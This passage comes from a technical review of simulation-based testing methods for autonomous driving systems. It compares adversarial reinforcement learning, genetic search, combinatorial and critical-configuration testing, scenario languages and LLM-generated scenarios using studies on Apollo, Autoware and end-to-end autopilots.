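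They also ran the manual tests for only ten hours, or 120 stretches of five minutes. If we treat these as independent, the true crash rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent per stretch, at 95 per cent confidence, even though no crashes occurred. At that rate, 4,167 hours of manual tests would have produced more than 1,200 crashes. The true number might be zero, but we can't determine that from ten hours of testing.

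There is still good evidence that the agent became better than the manual tests at causing crashes. In the range of 17 to 30 m/s, about a quarter of the episodes after the first crash also ended in a crash. If the hand-defined manoeuvres had been as likely to cause a crash, ten hours of them would almost certainly have included one. The agent needs long training, but each hour of testing after that causes far more crashes.

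The 11,227 crashes also represent far fewer faults, because each training run tended to settle on one way of causing crashes. In one run, the agent sped up and slowed down repeatedly until the car behind was accelerating hard towards it, then braked as hard as it could. In another, it slowed both cars down, then accelerated to top speed and braked when the other car was catching up.

Both tricks work because the imitation network keeps accelerating whenever it is more than two seconds behind the car in front, even if that car is already braking. Fixing this one flaw might therefore prevent thousands of the crashes. Kuutti and colleagues recommend combining several training runs to find different kinds of crash, which adds to the computing time.

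The crashes were mostly avoidable. The agent always drove in front, stayed within its speed range and could not brake harder than 6 m/s². At 30 m/s, the target headway of two seconds gives the car behind a gap of 60 m. Suppose the road is as slippery as the experiment allowed, which limits this car's braking to about 3.9 m/s², while the agent brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 to 17 m/s. The car behind loses 7.5 m of its gap because of its weaker braking, plus 13 m for each second it takes to react. With a one-second reaction time, it would still have a gap of about 40 m.

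### Three ways of choosing tests from one model

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*. They tested two prototypes of an emergency braking system, which detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. All the tests came from one model of possible traffic situations, based on the test protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. A situation could include up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, with different positions and speeds.

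The researchers then used three methods to generate tests from this model. Combinatorial testing produced a suite of 978 tests that covered every pair of parameter values. A genetic algorithm searched for situations with a short time to collision, and random testing picked values without guidance. Because the genetic algorithm and random testing depend on chance, the researchers repeated each ten times, with roughly 900 to 1,020 tests per repetition. They also ran a combinatorial suite of 21,418 tests that covered every combination of three parameter values.

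The researchers divided the crashes into five types. The car could hit the vehicle in front, or hit either of the two pedestrians with its front or its side.

| Method | Crashes, first system | Crash types, first system | Crashes, second system | Crash types, second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (average of ten) | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Random testing (average of ten) | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
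| Combinatorial, all pairs | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Combinatorial, all triples (21,418 tests) | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

The genetic search caused five times as many crashes as random testing in the first system and almost 12 times as many in the second, but it found only slightly more types of crash. The suite covering all pairs caused far fewer crashes than the search but found more types in both systems.

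Klück and colleagues explain this by noting that a genetic algorithm concentrates on tests similar to those that have already caused crashes. In the first system, crashes with the pedestrian from the right were easy to cause, because parked vehicles could hide that pedestrian or the radar might not cover where the pedestrian entered the road. The pedestrian from the left had to cross the oncoming lane first and was visible for longer. Once the search had found crashes with the pedestrian from the right, it spent most of its remaining tests on similar situations.

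In the second system, none of the roughly 9,400 search tests or 9,780 random tests made the front of the car hit the pedestrian from the left. The suite covering all pairs found one such crash with only 978 tests, but luck may have helped, and another suite covering the same pairs might have missed it.

But chance can't easily explain why random testing found none. In the suite covering all triples, 286 tests, or 1.3 per cent, ended with this type of crash. At that rate, the random tests should have produced about 130 such crashes. They must have included the dangerous combinations much less often, even though they drew on the same model, so random testing is not a fully neutral baseline. One possible reason for the difference is that the random generator drew combinations first and then discarded the invalid ones, which can make some kinds of situation much rarer than others.

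The search's results also varied a lot between repetitions. In the second system, one set of tests caused 109 crashes and another caused 661, though both used the same algorithm and about the same number of tests. Someone who ran the search only once could have concluded that it was three times or almost 20 times as good as random testing.

Covering all triples guaranteed more thorough testing but took much longer. At 30 seconds per test, the 978 tests take about eight hours on one simulator and the 21,418 tests take more than a week. Only the larger suite found all five failure types in both systems, though one of the ten genetic searches also found all five in the first system. The rarest type in the first system was a crash with the vehicle in front. The larger suite caused it twice, the ten searches together five times and the ten random sets together once. The searches caused more of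 these crashes with about half as many tests in total, but eight of the ten searches caused none.

Klück and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. They suggest using search to find failures quickly during development, and combinatorial testing for a final assessment, where covering every combination matters more. They add that random testing may be enough for an immature system.

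These results cover only moving vehicles and pedestrians, because the model left out the road layout and other fixed surroundings. An emergency braking system is also much simpler than a self-driving car. Crash types are only a rough substitute for faults, because two crashes of the same type may have different causes and one fault may cause several types of crash.

### Genetic search on Apollo

*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues, 2021) compared genetic search with random testing on Baidu's Apollo 6.0, a complete driving platform. In the SVL simulator, a pedestrian crossed the road from the right while Apollo drove towards its destination. The tests varied the pedestrian's path and speed, the time of day, the weather and the colours of the road users.

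With the same limit of 200 runs of about ten seconds each, or just over half an hour in all, the genetic search caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. Its collisions were also more varied. The researchers represented each test as a list of numbers between −1 and 1 and measured variety by the distance between the lists. The average distance from one failing test to the others ranged from 4.1 to 4.7 for the search and from 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

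However, the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of everything around it, so the experiment didn't test whether Apollo could recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. A dark coat or a rainy night could not make the pedestrian harder to detect, but such details still counted towards the variety of the collisions. Two tests could therefore be rated very different even though they posed much the same problem for Apollo.

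Many of the collisions also did not recur when Ebadi and colleagues repeated the same test, mainly because Apollo doesn't always respond the same way. This makes it hard to say how much better the search was, especially as its score gives a large bonus for any collision, even one that happened by chance. The researchers reported averages to reduce the effect of this variation, but a count of collisions that recur in, say, four out of five repeats would be more useful to a developer.

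### When reinforcement learning lost to random testing

Small details of measurement can change which method appears better. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which reinforcement learning had beaten random testing. They kept the original settings but removed a confounding factor in how the experiment measured collisions. Reinforcement learning then did no better than random testing.

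The researchers suspected two problems with the original algorithm. Parts of its reward gave it contradictory or useless feedback, and it had to sort continuous quantities into a limited number of bands. If one band covers gaps from 10 to 20 m, the algorithm can't learn that a gap of 11 m is more dangerous than one of 19 m. After the researchers addressed both problems, their new version did beat random testing.

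The replication shows that a complicated automated search can perform no better than chance, which would have gone unnoticed without random testing as a baseline. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is useless for finding failures.

### Calculating where driving gets difficult

Engineers can also choose tests by calculating which situations are hardest, a method Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call critical configuration testing. They applied it to junctions, merging and lane changes in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*.

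A car at a yield sign has to wait if another car is about to enter the junction, and can go if the other car is far away. The most difficult cases lie near the boundary between these two situations, and an engineer can work out roughly where that is with simple physics.

Take InterFuser, which reaches a top speed of only 5 m/s (18 km/h). From a standstill, it needs about 4.8 seconds to clear a junction 20 m long. If another car approaches at 5 m/s, that car travels

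5 × 4.8 = 24 m

in the same time. InterFuser can therefore cross safely if the other car is at least 24 m from the junction. It also needs room to stop on the far side. If another vehicle is standing there, it has to be at least 2.3 m beyond the junction, which is InterFuser's braking distance at 5 m/s.

For merging, the approaching car also needs room to brake behind the ego vehicle afterwards. If v is the approaching car's speed, T the time the ego vehicle needs to merge, and B(v) the braking distance from speed v, the smallest safe distance is

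vT + B(v)

These calculations assume the worst case, in which the approaching car keeps going at the highest permitted speed and the vehicle on the far side doesn't move. Any slower traffic would make the task easier. A car that can handle the worst case should also handle the others, so a few tests might be enough.

Li and colleagues measured braking distances by placing an obstacle in front of the car and moving it further away until the car could stop in time. They also timed the car over different distances on an empty road. Neither measurement requires the driving software's code. By the definitions used here, both are manually designed black-box tests.

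In practice, the experiments varied the distance to the approaching car from 0 to 40 m and the distance to the stationary vehicle from 0 to 520 m, and repeated each combination five times because results could differ between runs. For InterFuser starting from a standstill at a yield sign, that makes 165 combinations and 825 runs. The calculation gives a point to test around, but a computer still has to run a grid of tests near it.

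InterFuser crossed the junction safely when the other car was 30 m or more away, but it never waited as it should have when the other car was close. With the other car 5 to 15 m away and room to stop on the far side, it drove into the junction every time, so both cars were in it at once. When the other car was 2.5 m away, most runs ended in a collision.

The other three systems were TransFuser, MILE, whose neural network controls the steering and speed directly, and LMDrive, which is built around a large language model. The results differed a great deal between situations:

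| Situation | What the four systems did |
|---|---|
| Merging | All four could wait and merge safely, but all four also had collisions |
| Changing lanes | Only InterFuser changed lanes; the others stayed put even when the way was clear |
| Junction with a yield sign | None of the four waited safely |
| Junction with traffic lights | InterFuser and MILE mostly crossed in time, TransFuser always stopped, and LMDrive failed in every test |

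Li and colleagues then tested LMDrive with no traffic except one stationary car ahead. It couldn't overtake that car even from 100 m away. At junctions, it often turned right when its route went straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.

The end-to-end systems failed about as often overall as four modular systems, including Apollo and Autoware, had in earlier tests. Some of the end-to-end systems also left the road or their planned route.

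### What a general benchmark found instead

All four end-to-end systems had already driven on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark in which the ego vehicle follows long routes among 100 to 200 other vehicles. Along the way, it meets scripted hazards, such as a cyclist crossing the road. Its score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each incident. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, for example. A car that completes 90 per cent of a route but does both of these things once gets

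90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8 points

Li and colleagues ran the four systems on four sets of Leaderboard routes and examined each incident. On these routes, InterFuser, TransFuser and LMDrive had no collisions while merging, and InterFuser and LMDrive had none at junctions with priority rules. In the critical configuration tests, all four systems collided in both situations.

One reason is that the Leaderboard places the other vehicles at random and starts them from a standstill. A vehicle therefore only occasionally reaches a junction just when the decision to wait or go is difficult, whereas the calculated tests create that timing deliberately.

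But the Leaderboard also revealed faults that the calculated tests missed. MILE ran as many as 1.71 red lights per kilometre on one set of routes, yet it seemed to handle traffic lights well in the calculated tests. Each of those tests began just as the light turned yellow, so a car that ignored traffic lights altogether would often clear the junction in time. Li and colleagues discovered the problem when they gave MILE and InterFuser a light that was already red and both drove through it.

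Several other faults appeared only in ordinary driving. TransFuser caused 15 crashes on one set of routes while following other traffic. InterFuser often stopped for red lights in the middle of the road, well before the junction, and then ran out of time to finish the route. An engineer would not find these faults by calculating critical distances, because the situations are not supposed to be difficult.

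The Leaderboard's scores are harder to interpret than its individual incidents. Other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 collisions in normal traffic, but the ego vehicle lost points for those too. TransFuser came second overall, even though it caused the most collisions in normal traffic. In the calculated tests, the same driving software controls every moving car, so any collision between them counts against that software.

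### Do searches mostly create impossible situations?

Li and colleagues criticise tests that are impossible to pass, which a search can easily produce. In their study of the four end-to-end systems, they also claim that critical configuration testing is "much more effective in detecting real defects" than search methods.

The first criticism is fair, because adaptive stress testing and Teach-to-Crash both found unavoidable crashes. The second claim has much less support, because the experiment compared the method with the Leaderboard, which isn't a search. Testing the claim would require running a search such as *AV-FUZZER* on the same four systems, removing the unavoidable crashes, and comparing the remaining faults.

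A search can stay within physical limits. Kuutti and colleagues limited how hard the front car could brake, and Corso and colleagues counted a crash as a failure only if the ego vehicle had responded improperly. An engineer could also use the formulas for critical configurations to restrict the search to scenarios in which the ego vehicle still has a safe option.

The calculated tests also have a weakness, because they take the driving software's abilities as given. Li and colleagues measured braking distance by letting each system brake for an obstacle in its own way. A system that brakes late or gently will have a longer braking distance, so the calculation will give it easier tests. Low speed can also hide a problem. TransFuser, which has a top speed of 4 m/s, was 1.9 m from a 20 m long junction when the light turned yellow. It needs about 5.5 seconds to get across, but the lights on the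 crossing road turn green after five. The method therefore doesn't count it as a failure that TransFuser always stops, although such a low top speed is an obvious problem.

A few tests are also enough only if a car that passes a hard test will pass the easier ones, but each of the four systems passed a harder test and failed an easier one in at least one situation. InterFuser, for instance, occasionally had a collision when it merged from a standstill with the approaching car 15 to 25 m away and the stationary car hundreds of metres ahead, but it merged safely when the stationary car was much closer. In those collisions, it had already merged and stopped behind the stationary car when the car behind failed to stop.

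An engineer who tested only the calculated boundary would have missed these collisions. Li and colleagues found them because they also tested a wide grid around that boundary. A grid works with two distances, but with ten parameters it would be far too large, and testers would have to use a search instead.

Searches have also found failures unrelated to distances and braking, such as Apollo misreading a traffic light near a group of bins.

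### Budgets, failure counts and the age of the systems

These experiments can't be combined into a single ranking, because they gave the methods different budgets and counted different things:

| System tested | Simulation given to each method | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two car-following networks | 10 hours of manual tests, up to 4,167 hours of adversarial tests per network | A collision |
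| Two emergency braking systems | About 900 to 1,020 tests, plus one suite of 21,418 | A collision, sorted into five types |
| Apollo 6.0 with perfect perception | 200 runs | A collision with the pedestrian |
| Four end-to-end systems | Different for each method | Collisions, broken traffic rules, blockages and wrong routes |

The result can depend heavily on how failure is defined. If the lane-change tests had counted only collisions, TransFuser, MILE and LMDrive would have looked excellent, because a car that doesn't change lanes rarely hits anything. Collision counts can also be too high, because the Leaderboard may record the same accident several times when two vehicles stay in contact. Li and colleagues had to remove these duplicates by hand.

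Methods that run the same number of tests can take different amounts of work to set up. Klück and colleagues point out that a genetic search takes trial and error, because someone has to design its score and adjust how often it combines and changes scenarios. For combinatorial testing, the engineer mainly has to decide how many parameters to cover together. All three of their methods also relied on the same model of traffic situations, and the test counts don't include the work of building it.

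The systems also differ in age and ability. The two car-following networks date from 2019 and receive only three or four numbers at each step. The end-to-end systems, published between 2022 and 2024, process camera images and, in most cases, lidar data, but none drives faster than 6.5 m/s. Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds can hide faults. Testing a better system would probably also change how the methods compare, because random testing tends to do worse relative to other methods as failures become rarer.

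More recent experiments, such as those by Shimanuki and colleagues in 2025 and Kim and colleagues in 2026, have mostly compared automated methods with each other. None of the experiments, old or new, gave engineers and an automated search the same driving software, simulator and amount of time. Such a comparison would have to count the hours engineers spend writing scenarios, as well as the hours they spend setting up the search and sorting the crashes it finds. For now, the claim that automated search finds more faults than engineers do rests largely on experiments that gave the engineers' tests far less time or left them out entirely.

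## How can engineers' knowledge guide an automated search?

Even when an algorithm picks every test, engineers first decide what it can pick from. Ramakrishna and colleagues publish example settings for their automated tool, which runs in CARLA. The engineer chooses the town and route and sets ranges for rain and cloud (0 to 100), traffic density (0 to 10), pedestrian density (0 to 3) and time of day (−90 to 90, apparently the sun's height in degrees). The engineer also limits how quickly these values can change, so a clear sky can't suddenly turn into a downpour.

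The settings also state which kinds of bad driving the tool should measure. In the example, leaving the road counts, but departing from the planned route doesn't, so a search with these settings has no reason to look for wrong turns. The tool adds up the infractions it measures:

score = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

Each I is the amount of one kind of infraction and each w is its weight. Ramakrishna and colleagues took their weights from a public CARLA competition, but the engineer can change them. If she gives red lights a large weight and lane markings a small one, the search will favour conditions in which the car runs red lights.

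An engineer can also supply the scenarios the search starts from, restrict what other road users may do, and decide afterwards which failures deserve attention. Each lets her use what she knows about traffic, but may exclude failures that matter.

### Starting from real crashes

Engineers can use crash records to decide where to search. For the experiment with Apollo, Zhou used videos of 143 crashes between two passenger cars in China from 2017 to 2023. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, so the experiment covered only those.

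The first step was to work out what the cars had done before each crash. If a car takes 20 frames of a 25-frame-per-second video to travel between two marks 10 m apart, it needs 0.8 seconds, so its speed is 12.5 m/s. Reconstruction software then estimated the rest of the movement. After removing outliers, Zhou had a range for each of the four parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of the rear car | 9 to 16.5 m/s |
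| Speed of the front car | 5.5 to 15.5 m/s |
| Distance between them | 13.5 to 32.5 m |
| Average braking of the front car | 0.05 to 1.85 m/s² |

In the simulation, Apollo drove the rear car. The search changed one parameter at a time and then looked for the nearest scenarios it had not yet tried. It made small changes after a crash and much larger ones after a safe run. Like simulated annealing, it sometimes accepted a safer scenario to avoid getting stuck. Zhou also used knowledge of driving to give some changes a higher starting score, including slowing the front car and making it brake harder.

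Each method had a budget of 11,000 tests:

| Method | Tests that ended in a crash | Reported coverage of crash scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's search | 23.02% | 96.83% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.47% | 77.25% |
| Random testing | 4.37% | 25.05% |

The coverage figures are higher than the true coverage because Zhou counted only crash scenarios found by at least one of the tested methods, which included a simpler version of the new search. We can estimate the true coverage from the random tests. They found about 480 crash scenarios, or 25.05 per cent of those counted, so all the methods together found about 1,920. Zhou's search found 96.83 per cent of these, or about 1,860. But if 4.37 per cent of all 60,480 scenarios lead to a crash, there are about 2,640 to find, and the search found only about 70 per cent of them.

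The same arithmetic reveals an inconsistency. If 1,860 crash scenarios were 23.02 per cent of the tests, the search tried about 8,100 different scenarios, not 11,000. On these figures, it found about 25 per cent more crash scenarios than the genetic algorithm, possibly with fewer tests. That is still a good result, but it is a smaller advantage than the roughly 70 per cent suggested by the crash percentages alone.

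The experiment doesn't show how much the crash records helped, because all the methods used the same ranges. To find out, Zhou would have had to run the same search with ranges from ordinary traffic or from an engineer's judgement.

The records also left out some important situations, such as emergency braking. A front car that brakes at an average of at most 1.85 m/s² is slowing gently, and in an emergency it may brake several times as hard. The search therefore couldn't find crashes like the one in *AV-FUZZER* in which a car ahead of Apollo hit a stationary vehicle and stopped abruptly.

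For the surroundings, Zhou aimed to choose the most common value in each category. Zhou chose a straight, dry, six-lane road on a clear day, with no traffic lights and nothing blocking the view, although four-lane roads were more common in the records. If these seven features occurred independently, only about 3 per cent of the crashes would have had all of them. Some of the features surely occur together, so the true share may be higher, but a combination of common features can still be rare.

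Crashes by human drivers may also be a poor guide to where software fails. Many people hit the car in front because they are looking at something else. Apollo doesn't get distracted, but it may mistake two cars for one, which a person would rarely do.

### Describing a situation and letting software build it

An engineer who wants to test overtaking knows what overtaking looks like but may not want to work out every car's speed and position. Scenario languages let her leave some of these values to the computer.

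Scenario languages differ in how much they let the engineer leave unspecified. The XML version of OpenSCENARIO describes a scenario step by step, including when each car should act. In Scenic, the engineer can give a range or a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, such as a gap between 10 and 20 m, and a sampling program picks the numbers. A newer language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, lets the engineer state what must be true at certain points without specifying how the cars get there.

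*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of overtaking in this language. Car 1 starts 10 to 20 m behind car 2 in the same lane. It must then move into a lane to the left of car 2, get 1 to 10 m ahead, and finish in the same lane as car 2, 5 to 10 m ahead. The description takes 16 lines, compared with the 258 that Lou and colleagues reported for a simple cut-in, though the comparison is rough because the manoeuvres differ.

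The difficult part is turning such a description into a drive that a simulator can run. Some commercial tools can do this, and Bartocci and colleagues built an open-source one called RoadLogic. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the description into a chain of stages, with conditions for moving from one to the next.
2. A logic solver looks for a rough plan. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and divides time into steps of, for example, one second. At each step, a car may change its speed and move over by at most one lane. The solver keeps adding steps until the plan meets every condition.
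3. A motion planner turns the rough plan into smooth driving that real cars could manage.
4. A monitor checks the finished run against the original description. If the run doesn't match, RoadLogic discards it and makes a new plan.

In hand-written tests, a car may brake early and avoid the situation the engineer wanted. In the last step, the monitor detects when this happens, so the engineer doesn't have to inspect every run.

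Bartocci and colleagues tried RoadLogic on seven descriptions, including following another car, overtaking and avoiding a parked vehicle. They generated ten runs from each, and all 70 matched their descriptions. Most took only minutes to produce. But runs from the same description were very similar, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one.

To get more variety, the researchers chose values such as the starting distances at random before calling the solver, and generated 50 runs from each description. These runs differed much more, but some no longer matched the description and others timed out. The hardest description required one car to overtake another that kept to its lane. Overtaking took two lane changes, so the solver had to plan much further ahead.

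One run met all the conditions for overtaking, but most people would not call it overtaking. Both cars started in the middle lane. Car 1 moved left and got ahead, and then car 2 moved into the left lane behind it. Car 1 never returned to its original lane, but the description only required both cars to end up in the same lane. Bartocci and colleagues fixed this by requiring car 2 to stay in its lane. A person had to look at the result to notice that the description was incomplete, and only a person could decide whether the strange version was also worth testing.

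In these experiments, Bartocci and colleagues measured how well RoadLogic creates scenarios, not how many failures the scenarios reveal. The same motion planner drove all the cars. If Apollo drove one of them, that car might not follow the plan, and the monitor might reject many more runs. RoadLogic is also limited to motorway-like roads for now, and they tested it with only a few cars at a time.

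### Keeping other road users realistic

A genetic algorithm combines parts of different scenarios without checking whether the result is realistic. If it combines a car with a pedestrian, it may produce a pedestrian who runs at 50 km/h. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by limiting the size and speed of each type of road user. Pedestrians move at 4.5 to 10.5 km/h, cyclists at 6 to 30 km/h and vehicles at 8 to 110 km/h. Many of the limits come from US government sources, including body measurements from the National Center for Health Statistics. When a new road user breaks a limit, the tool replaces the value with a random one from the permitted range.

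Each road user also needs a path that follows the direction of traffic. Huai and colleagues generate these paths with the kind of route-finding algorithm that Apollo uses to plan its own trips. The search can therefore give a cyclist any starting point on the map and any destination she could legally reach, without an engineer drawing the route.

Setting up a search by hand takes a lot of work. By Huai and colleagues' count, AV-FUZZER users must specify 12 values for each type of scenario. AutoFuzz needs 10 values plus 20 for each of the other road users. To place a single car, an engineer has to open the map in a special viewer, choose a point, look up its coordinates and calculate which way the car should face. On a map of San Francisco with 91 junctions, scenoRITA's scenarios covered all 91, while AV-FUZZER's stayed on one straight lane.

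The engineers' knowledge also determines what counts as a failure. Besides collisions, scenoRITA looks for four others:

- exceeding the speed limit by more than 8 km/h
- spending more than five seconds on the line between two lanes
- accelerating at more than 4 m/s²
- braking at more than 4 m/s²

Most of these thresholds come from Apollo's developers. A collision doesn't count if the other road user hit Apollo from behind or was on a lane boundary at the time, which usually means it was changing lanes.

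The collision rule removes many false alarms. In one 12-hour run, AV-FUZZER caused 190 collisions in 570 scenarios. Another car hit Apollo from behind in 69 of the collisions and changed lanes recklessly in the other 121, so none counted as Apollo's fault. But unlike Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule would also discard a crash in which another car cut in and Apollo had plenty of time to react but kept going.

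In 20 runs of 12 hours, five on each of four maps, scenoRITA found 5,617 violations, which a clustering program reduced to 1,146:

| Kind of violation | Number after removing duplicates |
|---|---|
| Too long between two lanes | 565 |
| Hard braking | 240 |
| Speeding | 208 |
| Fast acceleration | 71 |
| Collision | 62 |

Only about 5 per cent of the violations were collisions. Huai and colleagues removed duplicates only within each run, so the total may include the same violation several times if different runs found it.

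scenoRITA had several advantages in the comparison with the older tools. On the San Francisco map, it found 431 distinct violations to AV-FUZZER's 7, but it also ran about nine times as many scenarios in the same time. It used a simple simulation built into Apollo, which gives the planner the true positions of everything nearby and can run several scenarios at once. It also searched for all five kinds of violation, while AV-FUZZER searched only for collisions.

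On a smaller map, scenoRITA found 305 violations in 60 hours. AutoFuzz found 37 in 5 hours, with each run limited to one hour by technical problems. Because the search times differed so much, the totals don't show which tool is more efficient. AutoFuzz found more violations per hour (7.4 compared with 5.1), but that doesn't make it the better tool, since new violations usually get harder to find the longer a search runs.

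One of the collisions was clearly Apollo's fault. It was driving at 8.3 m/s behind a car moving at 3.3 m/s in the same lane. Apollo's prediction module predicted that the car would leave the road, so the planner didn't slow down even when the gap had shrunk to about 7 m. At that point, Apollo could have stopped by braking at 4.9 m/s², or matched the other car's speed by braking at about 1.8 m/s².

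If Apollo had stopped, scenoRITA would have recorded a hard-braking violation, because 4.9 is above the limit of 4. The limit makes sense for passenger comfort, but a car sometimes has to brake hard to avoid a crash. Some of the 240 hard-braking violations may therefore be good driving, and an engineer would have to look at the traffic to find out.

Three of the researchers also independently checked the clustering from 10 of the study's 30 runs, replaying scenarios to see whether those in the same group showed the same violation. They were satisfied with the groups.

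### Learning from human judgements of danger

People often recognise a dangerous situation more easily than they can write a formula for it. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) used such judgements to guide adaptive stress testing.

In their simulation, a neural network drove the ego vehicle on a three-lane motorway with 40 other vehicles. The search controlled the eight nearest, each of which could brake, accelerate, change lanes left or right, or carry on. This gives 390,625 possible combinations of actions per step, as in the earlier motorway example.

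The usual reward in adaptive stress testing depends on the probability of each choice. But the probability that one driver brakes while another changes lanes is hard to estimate, because drivers react to each other. Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore replaced the probability with a measure of danger.

They collected moments from simulated drives, and people labelled each one as dangerous or not. A neural network learned to predict these labels from the cars' positions, speeds and actions. It makes several predictions for the same moment, which differ more when it is unsure. Until the run ends, the reward at each step is

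(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h

Here μ is the average predicted chance that the moment is dangerous, and σ² is the variance of the predictions. The number β sets the strength of the reward, and h is a simpler measure based on the distance to the car ahead. If the network predicts 0.9 every time, σ² is zero and the reward is 0.9β. If its predictions vary, h gets more weight.

The weight on h never exceeds 0.25, because that is the highest variance σ² that predictions between 0 and 1 can have, reached when half are 0 and half are 1. The network's predictions therefore keep at least three-quarters of the weight, even when the network is most uncertain. A developer who wanted to protect the search from a badly trained network might choose a different formula.

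Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this reward with one that used only h. For the failures from both searches, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to calculate how much of each run was unsafe. The median share rose from 21 to 32 per cent in one of two starting situations, and the shares also shifted upwards in the other. This is fairly good evidence that the labels helped, because h already measures distance to the car ahead, which is close to what the safety formula checks.

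They also tried a reward based on the driving network's internal information instead of human labels. The network gives each possible action a value, and the search looked for moments when the best action's value was much higher than the average. This helped only slightly. A car with others on both sides and a safe gap ahead has only one good option, to carry on, so the reward is high even though the car isn't in danger. Just before an unavoidable crash, all the options are equally bad, so the reward is low.

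However, a larger share of unsafe driving doesn't mean the search found more faults. A run in which the car follows too closely for ten seconds scores higher than one in which it makes a single fatal mistake. The search also no longer looks for the most likely failure, which was the original purpose of adaptive stress testing. The network may also have learned the labellers' blind spots. If they thought a certain kind of merge was safe, the search is less likely to explore it.

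### Turning crash reports into tests with language models

Crash reports contain situations that an engineer might never think of, but someone has to turn them into scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) used a language model to do this with reports from a US government database. The database holds more than 2,500 detailed reports, each with a written account and a drawing of the scene.

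The model, GPT-4o mini, receives the account, the drawing and the relevant traffic rules. It fills in a form with fields for the weather, the road, the vehicles and the rule that someone broke. It doesn't write the simulation code, because language models often make mistakes in such code or invent details. The model then checks each field against the report and corrects any errors. Ordinary software inserts the answers into a template for a straight road, a curve, a junction or a T-junction.

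Reports rarely give exact speeds and positions, so the tool treats them as ranges and generates many variations. These ranges come partly from the report and partly from the template's default values, so an engineer doesn't have to choose them.

Safa and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the completed forms with descriptions that people had prepared. The model was right about all the details of the surroundings and the road, 98 per cent of those about the vehicles' movements and 97 per cent of those about the broken rules. These percentages count individual details, so the share of crashes described without any mistake could be lower. If a crash has 20 details and each is right 98 per cent of the time, the whole description is right about 67 per cent of the time.

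Even a correct form can lose important information, because the template sets every daytime crash at noon and every night-time crash at 10 p.m. A crash caused by low evening sun would become a test with the sun high. One of Lou and colleagues' interviewees had a car that couldn't tell lane markings apart at sunset, and tests made this way would not have revealed the problem.

Safa and colleagues ran the scenarios in CARLA with Autoware as the driving system. They report that the traffic violations from the original crashes, such as running a red light or crossing into the opposite lane, occurred consistently across 2,000 variations. This shows that the tool can recreate a crash situation. It is weaker evidence that the tool finds faults in Autoware, because the scenario, rather than Autoware, may control the car that breaks the rule.

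*Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) started from reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles collects about crashes involving self-driving cars. A DeepSeek language model extracted the road users and expressed their behaviour as a sequence of standard actions, such as turning or slowing down. Other software found a suitable stretch of road on the map and chose the lanes. This produced 33 starting scenarios in OpenSCENARIO format.

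The tool then took these scenarios apart and changed the pieces, such as a car's path, its size or the weather. It reassembled them one piece at a time, so each new scenario had one more element than the one it came from. This turned 33 scenarios into 4,373 valid files, or about 130 for each starting scenario. Ji and colleagues sorted the files into 1,519 types.

Running the files in CARLA revealed 1,788 cases of unexpected behaviour by Autoware. These included jerky driving and unreasonable decisions as well as safety problems, so the total is a poor guide to how often the car would crash.

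Adding one piece at a time also helps with diagnosis. If Autoware repeatedly passes a junction safely but repeatedly fails once the tool adds a parked lorry, the lorry is probably part of the cause. The search treated Autoware as a black box, but Ji and colleagues needed white-box access to explain the failures, so they read Autoware's source code to find the faults behind them.

Both tools use the language model at the start and leave the variations to ordinary software. Teach-to-Crash uses its two models throughout the search, so they can adjust to each result. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't separate the benefit of two roles from the models' own ability. A single stronger model might do just as well.

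Language models reduce the work of writing scenarios, but in these experiments people still designed the forms, templates and prompts, decided which actions the tools could represent, prepared the correct answers for comparison and investigated the failures. Much of this work is needed only once, so the saving grows with the number of reports. Investigating failures is the exception, because more scenarios usually mean more failures.

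### What companies disclose about their own mix

Companies combine several of these sources. They record vast numbers of miles and hire crash experts to recreate rare events in simulation, according to Safa and colleagues. Shimanuki and colleagues report that Porsche, NVIDIA and Waymo also use artificially generated scenarios, and that industry leaders keep much of their method secret to protect their competitive advantage.

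Companies publish more detail about their results. Waymo, for instance, reported on more than 22 million miles of driving up to June 2024. According to a summary by Shimanuki and colleagues, its cars had 84 per cent fewer crashes with airbag deployment and 73 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in similar environments. Such figures are useful for judging the cars, but they don't include how many faults were found through hand-written scenarios, recorded drives or automated search. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which of the combinations tested on Apollo and Autoware resemble what companies do, or whether companies have found something better.
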